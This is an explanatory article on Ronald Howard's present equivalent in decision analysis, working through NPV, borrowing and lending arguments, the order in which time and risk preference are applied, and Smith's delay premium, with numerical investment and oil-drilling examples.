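# Present equivalent: Ronald Howard's method for valuing time streams in decision analysis

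## What a present equivalent is and how it relates to net present value

A present equivalent is the single sum of money, received now, that a decision maker finds exactly as good as a given series of future gains and losses. Decision analysts use it to compare alternatives that pay different amounts at different dates. Most investment decisions involve both this difficulty and uncertainty about the amounts themselves. A power company choosing between a dam and a gas turbine faces both, because the dam costs more to build and less to run, and the price of gas in fifteen years is unknown.

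Decision analysis is a formal method for making such choices. The analyst lists the alternatives, puts probabilities on what might happen, asks the decision maker what they want, and works out which alternative follows from these. Ronald Howard, an engineer who joined Stanford in 1965 and taught there for decades, named the field. Abbas, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Good Decisions* that when a participant in a General Electric seminar asked Howard whether the theory he was teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste, he said "Of course," and then spent the night wondering how.

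A *time stream* is a series of amounts received or paid at stated dates, with no uncertainty about any of them. *Time preference* is how a decision maker trades amounts at one date against amounts at another. A *present equivalent* reduces a time stream to a single number, based on that preference.

Uncertainty has a parallel set of terms. *Risk preference* is how a decision maker values an uncertain amount compared with a sure one. The *certain equivalent* (many authors write "certainty equivalent") is the sure amount that the decision maker finds exactly as good as an uncertain one. If someone would trade a coin flip between $100,000 and nothing for $43,800 but no less, their certain equivalent for the flip is $43,800, even though its average payoff is $50,000. A *utility function* represents risk preference by assigning a number to every amount, so that the person prefers the gamble whose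 numbers have the higher average. A common choice is −exp(−x/R), where x is the amount in dollars and R is the *risk tolerance*. A larger R means less aversion to risk. The $43,800 above comes from an R of $200,000. According to *Evaluating Income Streams* (Smith 1998), a person with this R is roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing a fifty-fifty chance of winning $200,000 or losing $100,000.

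Howard's later work uses different terms for some of these ideas. Howard (2004) proposed "u-value" for utility in *Speaking of Decisions*, arguing that the old terms confuse students and clients. Smith (2004), a former student of Howard's, replied in *Precise Decision Language* that the new language was hard to follow without mental translation.

### Howard's 1968 account of time preference

In a 1968 paper on the foundations of decision analysis, Howard divided the question of what a decision maker wants into three parts: value, time preference and risk preference. The analyst starts with value, assigning a single number to each possible outcome, in money if the decision is about allocating money. Howard applied this even to outcomes that involve loss of life or limb. Risk preference comes last, and Howard introduced it by noting that few people would bet next year's salary at double or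 nothing, though the bet is fair.

Howard described time preference as a "greed-impatience tradeoff". People and organisations want more and want it now, but they usually have to choose between more later and less now. The paper's examples included the choice between hydroelectric and gas turbine power and the choice between capital goods and consumer goods.

The usual treatment, Howard reported, is to specify one discount rate and prefer the alternative with the highest present value. A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which one scales a future amount down to an amount now. *Net present value*, or NPV, is the sum of a stream's amounts after that scaling:

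NPV = c₀ + c₁/(1 + d) + c₂/(1 + d)² + …

Here c₀ is the amount now, c₁ the amount in one year, and so on, with payments counted as negative, and d is the discount rate. Howard warned that even within this framework choosing the rate is not easy, because it involves how the organisation interacts with its financial environment. Presumably that means what the organisation pays to borrow and what else it could do with the money. (Howard then applied the utility function to the resulting present values. Why time should come before risk is a separate argument.)

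Suppose an investment costs $100,000 now and pays $60,000 at the end of each of the next two years. At 5%, the first payment is worth 60,000/1.05, or about $57,143, today, and the second is worth 60,000/1.1025, or about $54,422. Together they are worth about $111,565, so the NPV is about $11,565. If the payments are $50,000 each, they are worth about $92,970 today, and the NPV is about −$7,030.

### A point of indifference and a formula

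Under some conditions, the first stream's NPV of $11,565 is also its present equivalent. NPV is calculated from the amounts, the dates and a rate, so anyone who uses the same inputs gets the same answer. A present equivalent, however, depends on the decision maker's preferences. An analyst can find it directly by offering the decision maker a choice between the stream and a sum now, then adjusting the sum until they no longer care which they get. This procedure doesn't use a discount rate, and two people can give different answers without either having made a mistake.

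The decision maker's preferences must be consistent. Barrager (1975), in *Assessment of Simple Joint Time/Risk Preference Functions*, a Stanford report from Howard's research programme, sets out the requirements. The decision maker must be able to rank any two streams, always prefer more to less (the "greed" axiom), be willing to trade money in one period for money in another, and not have circular preferences. Someone who prefers stream A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with the original stream. If a person meets these requirements, there is a single point at which they switch from refusing offers of money now to accepting them, provided that some sum is low enough to refuse and another is high enough to accept.

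The history of the terms loosely reflects the distinction. Howard used "present value" in his 1968 paper. Owen (1979), in *Decisions that Affect Outcomes in the Distant Future*, another report from the Stanford programme, takes the phrase "present value equivalent" from A. B. Pollard's 1969 Stanford dissertation and defines it by indifference, as the income that, spent at given prices, leaves a person as well off as a given pattern of consumption would. Owen also notes, crediting Barrager, that this sum need not equal the pattern's present value. Howard and Abbas (2015) devote a chapter of *Foundations of Decision Analysis* to time preference for investment cash flows. It is unclear who first shortened the phrase to "present equivalent", which is also used outside Howard's school. A business economics text excerpted in Perlego's *Present Value* uses "the present equivalent of a future amount"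 to mean simply a discounted sum.

Engineering economics has much the same idea, called equivalence. The course text from MIT OpenCourseWare calls two streams equivalent for a person, agency or company that is indifferent between them, and then presents net present value as the obvious cash amount to use. The second statement doesn't follow from the first without a reason why a person's indifference point should equal the net present value.

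### How borrowing and lending make the two equal

Access to a bank can make a present sum equivalent to a future one. In the simplest case, given in SaskOER's *Economic Equivalence*, a man can have $100 now or $105 in a year, and he has access to an account that pays 5%. He has no reason to prefer either, since he can deposit the $100 and have $105 in a year.

Smith states the general version, which works in both directions. If an investor can borrow and lend freely at 5%, they can borrow $111,565 today, put $100,000 into the investment that pays $60,000 twice, and spend the remaining $11,565 immediately. After a year they owe about $117,143, and the first $60,000 payment reduces the debt to $57,143. By the end of the second year the debt has grown to $60,000, and the second payment clears it. So the stream is at least as good as $11,565 now.

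Conversely, someone who receives $11,565 now can add $100,000 of their own, deposit the total at 5%, and withdraw $60,000 at the end of each year. This reproduces the stream to the dollar and leaves the account empty. So $11,565 now is at least as good as the stream, and the present equivalent must be $11,565.

When people can borrow and save at a bank, their impatience should affect when they spend their money, but not how they value the investment. A spendthrift might at first prefer $5,000 today to the investment, but this is a mistake, because they could take the investment, borrow against it, and have $11,565 today. A very patient person who would refuse $15,000 for the same stream is also wrong. They could deposit the $15,000 with the $100,000 that the investment would have cost, and withdraw about $61,850 in each of the two years, which is more than the stream pays.

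The argument is older than decision analysis. In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), the economist Irving Fisher argued that an investor should first choose the income stream with the highest present value, then borrow or lend to spend the money when they prefer. Economists call the result Fisher's separation theorem because it separates the investment decision from the investor's tastes.

It does depend on whether the amounts are income or consumption. Smith says explicitly that they are *income*, which the decision maker receives on a given date but need not consume then. If they were consumption, their dates would already be fixed, and the decision maker could not use the bank to move them.

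### Where the argument fails

In Smith's model, this result depends on the assumption that everyone can borrow and save at the same risk-free rate, with no limit on how much they borrow, lend or consume. The model even allows negative consumption, which is mathematically convenient but hard to interpret. A large company with good credit comes close to meeting these conditions, but a household often does not.

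In this example, savings earn 3% and loans cost 8%. The table gives the NPV, to the nearest $5, of a $100,000 outlay followed by two equal yearly payments.

| Each payment | NPV at 3% | NPV at 5% | NPV at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $14,810 | $11,565 | $6,995 |
| $55,000 | $5,240 | $2,270 | −$1,920 |
| $50,000 | −$4,325 | −$7,030 | −$10,835 |

The bank argument now gives a range for the present equivalent instead of a single value. Borrowing at 8% turns the $60,000 stream into $6,995 today, so its present equivalent is at least that. Saving at 3% turns $14,810 today into the stream, so its present equivalent is at most that. Where it falls in between depends on the person, including how impatient they are. If the question is only whether to invest, the answer is yes for the top row and no for the bottom row at either rate. For the middle row, an investor who needs cash soon and would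 have to borrow may reasonably turn down the $55,000 stream, while one with idle savings may reasonably take it.

Credit limits separate the present equivalent from NPV even further. Suppose people cannot borrow at all and can only save at 5%. Anyone with $11,565 to spare, on top of the $100,000, can still reproduce the $60,000 stream by saving, so nobody should value the investment above $11,565. But its value no longer has a lower limit. If a person needs their last $100,000 for an operation this month, the investment's present equivalent is far below zero, and its NPV is irrelevant.

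One of Owen's example preference patterns can also illustrate the warning about consumption with numbers. It ranks consumption in two periods by the product of the two amounts, so a person with these preferences likes some balance between them. Suppose this person must consume $20,000 this year and $84,000 next year. At 5%, the present value is $20,000 plus $80,000, or $100,000. If the person instead had $80,000 today and could spread it freely at 5%, they would spend $40,000 this year and $42,000 next year. The product of those amounts is the same as the product of $20,000 and $84,000, so the present equivalent of the original pattern is $80,000. This is $20,000 less than the present value because the person cannot borrow against next year.

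Barrager measured the same dislike of unevenness with a different quantity, the "uniform equivalent", which is the constant yearly amount that a person finds exactly as good as a varying one. When the variations are small, the uniform equivalent is below the average by roughly half the mean squared deviation times what Barrager called the coefficient of variation aversion. If that coefficient is 0.01 per thousand dollars, two years at $40,000 and $60,000 are worth about as much as two years at $49,500. Risk aversion cannot explain the $500 a year difference, because the example involves no risk. NPV doesn't account for it either, because at any discount rate it values an extra dollar in a given year the same whether that year's amount is high or low. This is sensible for income that one can move between years, but it poorly describes how people feel about consumption that they cannot move.

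Some goods have no bank at all. When Howard listed problems in which time preference matters, the development of national parkland came first, and nobody can deposit a summer's hiking at 5% and withdraw a longer one next year. The same goes for health and for years of life. One can still ask for a present equivalent, in money, of a stream of such goods, since the definition needs only a person able to compare the two. But the market rate no longer fixes the answer, and whoever picks a discount rate for these goods is making a judgement about value. (For public decisions this becomes a dispute in its own right.)

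Even for ordinary money, the choice of discount rate is worth checking. Smith notes that people sometimes make the bank argument using the return they could get elsewhere, say 12%, instead of the risk-free rate. At 12%, the $60,000 stream is worth only about $1,405. But an investment that earns 12% is seldom safe, so the higher rate usually adds risk to a calculation meant to account only for time. Howard thought an obvious test was to vary the discount rate and see whether the best decision changes.

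### Why internal rate of return and payback period are not substitutes

Many firms judge investments by measures other than NPV. Two common ones are the *internal rate of return*, which is the discount rate at which a stream's NPV is zero, and the *payback period*, which is the time until the receipts have covered the outlay. McNamee and Celona (2008) recommend NPV over both in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*.

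The payback rule ignores interest before the cut-off and all cash flows after it. The $50,000 stream returns its $100,000 in exactly two years, so a firm that accepts any investment with a two-year payback would accept it and lose the equivalent of $7,030.

The internal rate of return is more respectable. For the $60,000 stream it is about 13.1%, so the project is worth having at any discount rate below that. This is useful as a sensitivity test. When nothing is uncertain, choosing by the internal rate of return also gives the same answer as NPV in a yes-or-no decision about an ordinary investment, with one outlay followed by receipts. McNamee and Celona go too far in extending this to every decision without uncertainty, because the method can fail when the investor must choose between projects of different sizes. Paying $10,000 now to receive $12,000 in a year has an internal rate of return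 of 20%, but at a 5% discount rate it adds only about $1,430 of present value, against $11,565 for the $60,000 stream. The rate also may not be unique if a stream changes sign more than once. For example, paying $100 now, receiving $230 in a year and paying $132 the year after has an NPV of zero at both 10% and 20%.

McNamee and Celona's main objection is that the internal rate of return does not show *how much* better one alternative is than another. They are right that this matters under uncertainty, when a decision maker has to weigh possible gains against possible losses. An investor who does not know whether the yearly payments will be $60,000 or $50,000 stands to gain $11,565 or lose $7,030, and can at least begin to judge whether that is a good gamble. The corresponding internal rates of return are 13.1% and 0%, neither of which indicates a loss.

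## Why risk preference is applied after time preference

An investor who does not know whether the yearly payments will be $60,000 or $50,000 first writes out the time stream for each scenario and reduces it to its present equivalent. With a 5% bank, the present equivalents are $11,565 and −$7,030, respectively. The investor then assigns a probability to each scenario, applies their utility function to the two present equivalents, and takes the probability-weighted average of the results. Finally, they convert that average back into a sure sum, the certain equivalent.

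Suppose the scenarios are equally likely and the investor has an exponential utility function with a risk tolerance R of $50,000. The present equivalents average about $2,268. Their utilities are −exp(−11,565/50,000), or −0.79351, and −exp(7,030/50,000), or −1.15095, which average −0.97223. The certain amount with that utility is −50,000 × ln(0.97223), or about $1,408. So the investor should accept the investment, and should sell it to anyone who offers more than $1,408. Someone with an R below roughly $18,300 should turn it down.

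In the 1968 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Howard treated this order of calculation as one option among several. He wrote that describing time and risk preference jointly "is a problem that admits many solutions", and he adopted this one without arguing for it.

Applying risk preference after time preference suits the way an analyst works. In Howard's account, the analyst first builds a model without probabilities, then varies each variable across its range to see how much the present value changes. Howard put this phase at about 60% of the total effort, against 25% for probabilities and risk preference. The analyst needs a single number from each run of the model, so time preference has to be applied early. This makes the order convenient, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

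### What the utility function measures

Baucells and Sarin (2007) give a better reason in *Evaluating Time Streams of Income*. They assume that people value money for the consumption it buys and can borrow and lend at the same rate. Streams with the same NPV are then equally good, and the utility of a present sum is the utility of the best consumption plan it can buy.

Their example has two periods and no interest. A person receives $300 now and, later, either gains $100 or loses $50 at even odds, so their total is $400 or $250. Their utility is the sum of the logarithms of what they consume in each period. With $400 they would consume $200 in each period, and with $250 they would consume $125. A sure $158 in each period is exactly as good as this gamble, which makes the certain equivalent $316. Applying a logarithm directly to the totals of $400 and $250 also gives $316, without solving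 for consumption at all. (This assumes that the person learns the outcome before spending anything.)

The shortcut works this neatly only for logarithmic and power utility functions. With exponential utility for consumption, utility for money is still exponential, but its risk tolerance, R, is the discounted sum of the risk tolerances for each period's consumption. At 5%, an R of $50,000 for money that someone will spend over twenty years corresponds to only about $3,800 for a single year's consumption. Baucells and Sarin warn that a person may answer an analyst's questions about gambles as if they had to spend the winnings within some fixed period. The analyst would then get an R that is far too low. Using an R of $3,800 would mean rejecting the investment above instead of accepting it.

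### Two other orders of calculation

According to Baucells and Sarin, Keeney and Raiffa had noted in 1976 that people suggest three techniques in practice. Besides the utility of NPV, these are:

- *Discounted utility*: take the expected utility of the amount at each date, scale down the later ones, and add.
- *Discounted certain equivalents*: find the certain equivalent of the uncertain amount at each date, then discount these as if they were sure payments.

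Baucells and Sarin test both methods against the principle that a person should prefer to receive any given amount of income sooner. They prove that for anyone averse to risk, both methods violate this principle for some delays.

Under discounted utility, a risk-averse person prefers receiving half of a sum x now and half later to receiving all of x now, if the delay is short enough. We can scale the utility function so that receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving x has a utility of 1. Risk aversion means that the curve flattens as amounts grow, so half of x has a utility of more than ½, say ½ + h. If β is the factor that scales down later utility, the split has a total utility of (1 + β)(½ + h), which is more than 1 whenever β exceeds (½ − h)/(½ + h). That fraction is below 1, and β approaches 1 as the delay shrinks, so β exceeds it when the delay is short enough.

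The delay can be several years long. For an exponential utility function with an R of $50,000 and a sum of $50,000, the fraction is about 0.607. At 5% a year, β stays above this for ten years. An analyst using discounted utility would therefore advise a client to take $25,000 now and $25,000 in ten years rather than $50,000 now. But a client who takes the $50,000 can keep $25,000 and deposit the rest, which will grow to about $40,700 in ten years.

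This example involves no risk. The analyst chose a curved utility function to represent dislike of gambles, but in discounted utility the same curve also produces a dislike of uneven income. The problem is even worse for investments. On a scale where receiving nothing has utility 0 and no gain has a utility above 1, paying out $100,000 has a utility of about −6.39. Receipts in the next two years can add at most 1.86 after discounting, so the analyst would reject the outlay even if it returned a billion dollars each year.

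The proof about discounted certain equivalents compares two alternatives. Alternative A pays $50,000 now and $50,000 in a year. Alternative B is a coin flip between the same stream and $100,000 now. B can differ from A only by paying sooner, so everyone who prefers money sooner should choose B. Valuing each date separately, with an R of $50,000, gives B a certain equivalent of about $68,990 for the amount now ($100,000 or $50,000) and about $18,990 for the amount in a year (nothing or $50,000). With the later amount discounted at 5%, these add to about $87,080, while A is worth $97,620, so this method ranks A above B.

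This happens because the analyst has deducted for risk twice when there is hardly any risk. Whenever B pays less now, it pays more later, and the total is always $100,000. Taking present values first gives $100,000 or $97,620, with a certain equivalent of about $98,800, which correctly puts B ahead.

Valuing each date separately can also overstate an investment's value. In the original investment, the payments are either both high or both low. Separate valuation gives a certain equivalent of about $1,803 instead of $1,408 because it ignores that the low payments occur together.

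The utility of NPV never violates the principle. At a discount rate d, moving an amount Δ from next year to now raises the NPV by Δ − Δ/(1 + d). This is positive, and a higher NPV always has a higher utility.

How much these proofs establish depends on the principle. In an earlier version titled *A Paradox in Time Preference*, Baucells and Sarin (1999) defended it only for income, and only for a decision maker who can borrow and lend in a competitive market. They thought it had no appeal for consumption, since most people would rather eat one pizza in each of two periods than two at once and none later. So the proofs apply to roughly the same people as the bank argument for NPV. They also rule out only two particular rivals and don't show that the utility of NPV is the only acceptable rule.

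### How large the differences are

Baucells and Sarin illustrate the three methods with an example from Bell's *Evaluating Time Streams of Income* (1973). A firm can take on a project that is equally likely to bring a profit of $1 million or a loss of $90,000 in one year. The discount rate is 10%, and the firm's utility function is ln(x + 100,000).

The utility of NPV uses the present values, $909,091 and −$81,818. Adding $100,000 to each, averaging the logarithms, converting the average back to dollars and subtracting the $100,000 gives a certain equivalent of $35,451. The discounted certain equivalent applies the same steps to the undiscounted amounts, which gives $4,881 in a year, or $4,437 now. Discounted utility divides the average logarithm from that second calculation, about 11.561, by 1.1. The result, 10.510, is the logarithm of $36,666, and subtracting the $100,000 leaves −$63,334.

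(Bell reported +$36,000 for discounted utility, apparently because he forgot to subtract the $100,000.)

The choice of method matters less than these figures make it appear, because most of the difference comes from scaling down the utility of the firm's existing position along with the utility of the project. For a project certain to pay nothing, the discounted utility calculation divides the logarithm of 100,000 by 1.1, which converts back to about $35,112, so the certain equivalent of nothing is −$64,888. The project being valued has a higher certain equivalent, −$63,334, so by this standard the firm should accept it. Bell's later formulas avoid this problem by requiring that receiving nothing has a utility of zero. With that baseline, discounted utility values the project at about $4,427.

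The gap between $4,437 and $35,451 has a different cause. The NPV calculation treats the $100,000 as an amount now, while the discounted certain equivalent treats it as an amount in a year's time, so the firm has earned no interest on it. If it also grows at 10%, to $110,000, the discounted certain equivalent becomes $35,451 as well. The two methods should agree when all the money arrives on one date.

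| Method | Baucells and Sarin's figure | If nothing has a utility of zero | If the $100,000 also earns 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of NPV | $35,451 | $35,451 | $35,451 |
| Discounted certain equivalent | $4,437 | $4,437 | $35,451 |
| Discounted utility | −$63,334 | $4,427 | $31,766 |

The last column includes both changes. What began as a spread of almost $99,000 is now less than $4,000.

Whether the $100,000 should grow depends on what it represents. Bell described it as the level of debt at which the firm faces bankruptcy. If it is money in the bank, it earns interest, and $35,451 is the right answer. If it is a fixed limit that a lender has set, a loss of $90,000 next year leaves the firm only $10,000 from bankruptcy, and $4,437 may be closer to the right answer. The analyst has to find out which it is, because a rule about the order of calculation can't settle that.

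The proofs still hold after these changes. Changing the baseline of the utility function adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison between x now and x in two halves, so it can't reverse the result. Letting wealth earn interest raises the value of alternative B from about $87,080 to about $87,340, still far below A's $97,620. But the interest correction narrows the case against discounted certain equivalents. Baucells and Sarin say the method also fails for independent, normally distributed payments with exponential utility. If risk tolerance grows with interest in the same way, the method gives the right answer there too. It still fails when payments at different dates depend on each other, as they do in most investments.

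### Bell's model, Selden's model and market prices

Bell did not propose discounted utility for streams. He noted that a second payment is worth less to someone who has already received a first, and suggested counting only what it adds:

U = u(c₀) + β[u(c₀ + c₁) − u(c₀)]

This rule always favours money sooner, so it passes the test that the two rivals fail. Baucells and Sarin object that it is hard to say who would have such preferences. Their best guess is a person who enjoys contemplating savings that accumulate in a piggy bank at no interest. They think the rule would suit goods that people keep, such as words learned in a foreign language. Their criticism seems fair for money that people intend to spend.

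Bell looks beyond NPV because borrowing and lending rates differ, which leaves room for personal time preference. This reason is harder to dismiss, but it is an objection to NPV rather than to applying time preference first. An analyst can ask the decision maker for the present equivalent of each stream, whether or not it equals the NPV, and then apply the utility function to those present equivalents.

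Selden (1978) defends the opposite order in *A New Representation of Preferences over "Certain x Uncertain" Consumption Pairs*. Selden considers a person who knows what they will consume this period but not next period. The person first replaces next period's uncertain consumption with its certain equivalent, then uses time preference to compare the resulting pairs of sure amounts.

Selden wants to separate risk preference from time preference. In the usual two-period expected utility model, one curve determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. In Selden's example, each attitude has its own parameter. The usual model forces the two parameters to be equal, but Selden's model lets them differ, so an economist can study how a change in risk aversion alone would affect saving.

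This conflicts with Baucells and Sarin less than it might seem to. Selden's amounts are consumption, and consuming sooner is not always better. This period's consumption is also certain, so it can't rise when next period's falls, and a gamble like alternative B never comes up. Howard's order also keeps the two preferences separate, because the decision maker states their time preference over sure streams before anyone mentions risk. Selden's approach seems most useful for questions about saving, and much less useful for an investment with uncertain payments at several dates. Selden left the extension to more than two periods for later work.

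In finance, the order often makes no difference. Under the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of how markets price risk, the certain equivalent of a payment is its average minus an amount proportional to its covariance with the market's return (how far the two move together). Covariances add up across dates, so discounting the certain equivalents gives the same result as taking the certain equivalent of the NPV. In *Discounted Utility and Present Value*, Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues (2015) derive a more general pricing rule of this kind, which leaves no opportunity for riskless profit. Under this rule, the market discounts at a constant rate and behaves as if it were neutral towards risk.

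Baucells and Sarin accept discounted certain equivalents for companies whose shareholders are well diversified, provided the analyst takes the price of risk from the market and not from anyone's utility function. An entrepreneur with most of their wealth in one project is in a different position because they have to bear risks that other investors can diversify away, and the market pays nothing extra for those risks.

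An analyst who mixes the approaches counts some of the same risk twice. A 12% discount rate already includes a reward for risk, and at that rate the uncertain investment has an average NPV of about −$7,050, so the analyst would reject it before considering risk preference. Applying the utility function with an R of $50,000 then lowers this value to about −$7,760.

Baucells and Bodily (2024), in *The Discount Rate for Investment Analysis Applying Expected Utility*, address this problem for investors who could also put their money into treasuries or the stock market. They derive a unique discount rate for analyses that include all of the investor's capital. For the more common analysis, which leaves out capital not invested in the project, they recommend an adjusted rate that compensates for double-counting systematic risk, the part that moves with the market. People who agree on Howard's order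 therefore still have to decide which rate to use in the first step, and the risk-free rate may not be enough for an investor who also holds stocks.

### Which order people follow

People also seem to discount first. Öncüler and Onay (2009), in *How Do We Evaluate Future Gambles?*, concluded from three experiments that people first work out the present value of a future gamble and then adjust it for risk.

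*Intertemporal Prospect Theory* (Lampe and Weber, 2021) reports a larger test, with a representative sample and a design registered in advance. Each participant made 48 decisions about lotteries with payouts that day, after three months and after six months. A third of the lotteries had only gains, a third only losses, and a third both. Participants used a slider to show the point at which they would switch from the lottery to three equal, certain payments on the same dates.

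Lampe and Weber then compared two versions of prospect theory, a model of choice in which people give too much weight to small chances of large gains and losses. In one version, people weigh the probabilities separately at each date. In the other, they calculate the present value of each possible stream and weigh the probabilities of those present values. Lampe and Weber found that the present-value version predicted choices significantly better under every set of formulas they tried. It did equally well whether they calculated present values in utility or, as Howard did, in money.

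This is decent evidence, with some limits. The two versions make different predictions only if people distort probabilities, so the experiment can't show which order someone follows if they take probabilities at face value. Lampe and Weber also report conflicting earlier results: Rohde and Yu (2020) found support for present values, while Andreoni and colleagues (2017) favoured weighing each date separately. Lampe and Weber consider the support for separate weighing weak, because about half of the choices changed when the experimenters added an identical future risk to both options, which shouldn't happen if people value each date on its own.

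None of this shows how people *ought* to decide, and people make many mistakes with both time and risk. But the method depends on decision makers answering questions about their own preferences, and it probably helps if the questions come in an order they find natural.

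## When uncertainty is resolved late

Smith compares two gambles on a coin toss, each with an even chance of paying $1 million or nothing in ten years. The coin is tossed today in the first gamble and in ten years in the second. Howard's procedure gives both gambles the same value because the calculation does not depend on when the coin is tossed. At a discount rate of 8%, $1 million in ten years has a present value of about $463,200. For a person with a risk tolerance of $200,000, an even chance of receiving that sum or nothing has a certain equivalent of about $119,800.

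But anyone who can borrow and plan should prefer today's toss. A winner can borrow against the million and buy a bigger house this year, and a loser knows not to. Someone with the later toss spends ten years not knowing which house they can afford. Today's toss should still be preferred if it carries a small fee, even though the fee lowers both possible payoffs. No discount rate or utility function for income can produce this preference, because any that favours more money would favour the later toss, which has no fee.

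The bank argument for NPV relies on people being able to move money between years. They can't make full use of this if they don't yet know how much money there is to move.

Smith traces the problem to Markowitz's 1959 book on portfolio selection and to a 1968 paper by Matheson and Howard, so Howard knew about it early on. Drèze and Modigliani (1972) defined the loss from learning an outcome late in a two-period model, which Smith extended to many periods. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for people who care when they learn an outcome. No single utility function over payoffs can represent these people's choices. Smith says analysts seemed to ignore the problem in practice.

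### Smith's repair

Smith defines a project's value as the sure sum today that is exactly as good as the project, assuming that the person borrows and saves as well as they can in either case. Finding this sum usually means working out the best spending plan for every way that events could unfold. There is a shortcut if the person's utility for consumption is additive and exponential:

U = −k₀ exp(−c₀/r₀) − k₁ exp(−c₁/r₁) − … − k_T exp(−c_T/r_T)

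Here c_t is consumption in period t, r_t is the risk tolerance for that period's consumption, k_t is a weight that reflects time preference, and T is the last period the person plans for.

The analyst first discounts the cash in each scenario at the risk-free rate d, as before. They then work backwards from the last uncertainty to the first, replacing each with its certain equivalent and choosing the best option at each decision. The change is that an uncertainty resolved in period t gets its own *effective risk tolerance*:

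R_t = r_t/(1 + d)^t + r_{t+1}/(1 + d)^{t+1} + … + r_T/(1 + d)^T

The sum starts at t because a person can spread a gain or loss only over the periods that remain when they learn of it. Suppose someone plans for three periods (now, in one year and in two years), with a tolerance of $71,858 in each. At 8%, the effective tolerances are $200,000 for news today, $128,142 for news in a year and $61,607 for news in two years.

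If this person learns today of a gain with a present value of $100,000, they will spend about $35,900 more in each of the three periods. If they learn in a year, they will spend about $56,100 more in each of the last two. If they learn in the last period, they will spend the whole gain then, when it is worth $116,640. Each extra dollar spent in the same period adds less utility than the one before, so the gain is worth less to them if they learn of it late. For the same reason, a loss reduces their utility more if they learn of it late.

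The weights k_t and the person's initial wealth drop out of the calculation, so impatience still has no effect on the project's value. Once the analyst has discounted the cash, the date of payment doesn't matter either. For example, if the owner of a royalty due in twenty years knows the amount today, the delay doesn't reduce its value beyond that discounting.

The project's value then has three parts:

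Value = expected value − risk premium − delay premium

The expected value is the average NPV. The risk premium is the deduction that Howard's procedure already makes for risk. The *delay premium* is the person's further loss from learning some outcomes only after making some spending decisions.

### An oil-drilling decision

Smith applies this to an example from Raiffa's 1968 lectures on decision analysis. An independent oil prospector can drill now for $70,000, pay $10,000 for a seismic test and decide in a year whether to drill, or decline. The prospector sells any well one year after deciding to drill. In present values, drilling now loses $70,000 if the well is dry (probability 0.5), gains $50,000 if it is wet (0.3) and gains $200,000 if it is soaking (0.2). The test can show no structure (a bad sign), an open structure (better) or a closed structure (best).

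Under Howard's procedure, with a risk tolerance of $200,000, drilling immediately has a certain equivalent of −$3,322. The best plan, worth $5,900, is to test and then drill unless the test finds no structure.

With the three-period plan above, the prospector who drills now learns the outcome in a year, so the tolerance is $128,142:

−128,142 × ln[0.5 exp(70,000/128,142) + 0.3 exp(−50,000/128,142) + 0.2 exp(−200,000/128,142)] = −$13,196

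Under the testing plan, the prospector learns the test result in one year and the amount of oil in two years, so the analyst uses $61,607 for the oil and $128,142 for the test.

| Plan | Expected value | Risk premium | Delay premium | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill now | $20,000 | $23,322 | $9,874 | −$13,196 |
| Test, then drill unless there is no structure | $22,500 | $16,600 | $22,696 | −$16,796 |
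| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The prospector should now decline. Even a more cautious testing plan, drilling only after a closed structure, is worth −$7,366.

Smith also calculates what each outcome is worth given how the prospector would have spent money while waiting. A soaking well after a closed structure has an NPV of $190,000 but is worth only $66,141 received today, because the prospector learns most of the good news with one period left to enjoy it. A wet well has an NPV of $40,000 whatever the test result, but it is worth $30,144 today after a closed structure and only $16,304 after an open one. The closed structure made the prospector optimistic, so they had already started to spend more. That earlier spending also makes a dry well worse. Its NPV of −$80,000 is as bad as losing $116,874 today after a closed structure, compared with $95,260 after an open one.

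### How much depends on the short horizon

These delay premiums are large partly because the prospector's plan ends after two years, so news in the second year comes when only one period is left to adjust spending. Most people expect to go on spending for much longer.

In a footnote, Smith suggests an endless horizon with the same tolerance in every period as a first approximation. The effective tolerance then has a simple form:

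R_t = R₀/(1 + d)^t

If R₀ is still $200,000, the tolerance for news in a year is 200,000/1.08, or about $185,185, instead of $128,142. Drilling now is then worth

−185,185 × ln[0.5 exp(0.378) + 0.3 exp(−0.27) + 0.2 exp(−1.08)] ≈ −$4,864

The delay premium is the difference between −$3,322 and −$4,864, or about $1,540. It was $9,874 with the short horizon. The same calculation for other horizons, always with a tolerance of $200,000 today, gives these values:

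| Planning horizon | Tolerance for news in a year | Drill now | Best testing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $128,142 | −$13,196 | −$7,366 |
| 10 years | about $174,060 | −$6,160 | $1,590 |
| 20 years | about $181,510 | −$5,280 | $3,050 |
| Endless | $185,185 | −$4,864 | $3,695 |

Testing breaks even at a horizon of about six years. For a prospector with a longer horizon, the simple procedure gives the right first step, so the reversal in Smith's example comes mostly from its short horizon. The simple procedure still overstates the testing plan's value. Even with an endless horizon, that value falls by more than a third, from $5,900 to $3,695.

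Long delays can matter a great deal with any horizon. If the coin is tossed ten years from now, the endless-horizon tolerance is about $92,600 and the gamble is worth about $63,600, little more than half the $119,800 it is worth if the coin is tossed today.

The $63,600 can also be calculated from the gamble's value just before the toss in ten years. A person with a tolerance of $200,000 would then value it at about $137,300, which discounts to $63,600 now. Baucells and Sarin rejected this method, called discounted certain equivalents, but under the endless-horizon rule it gives the right answer for independent payments whose amounts the person learns only when they arrive. So the case for Howard's order is strongest when people learn the outcome early.

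### Early knowledge that changes no project decision

Decision analysts hold that information has value only if it can change a decision. Smith's argument shows that these decisions must include how much to spend and save, which analysts usually leave out of their models.

The owner of the later coin has nothing to decide about the gamble, but learning today how the coin will land would be worth about $56,200 to them, the difference between $119,800 and $63,600. A prospector who has already committed to drilling should pay up to about $1,540 (with an endless horizon) to learn immediately how much oil there is, because even though they can't take back the $70,000, they could use the information to adjust their household budget.

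Information that can change the project is often worth much more. If the prospector could learn the amount of oil today, before deciding whether to drill, they would drill only if the well would be wet or soaking, and the opportunity would be worth about $42,800.

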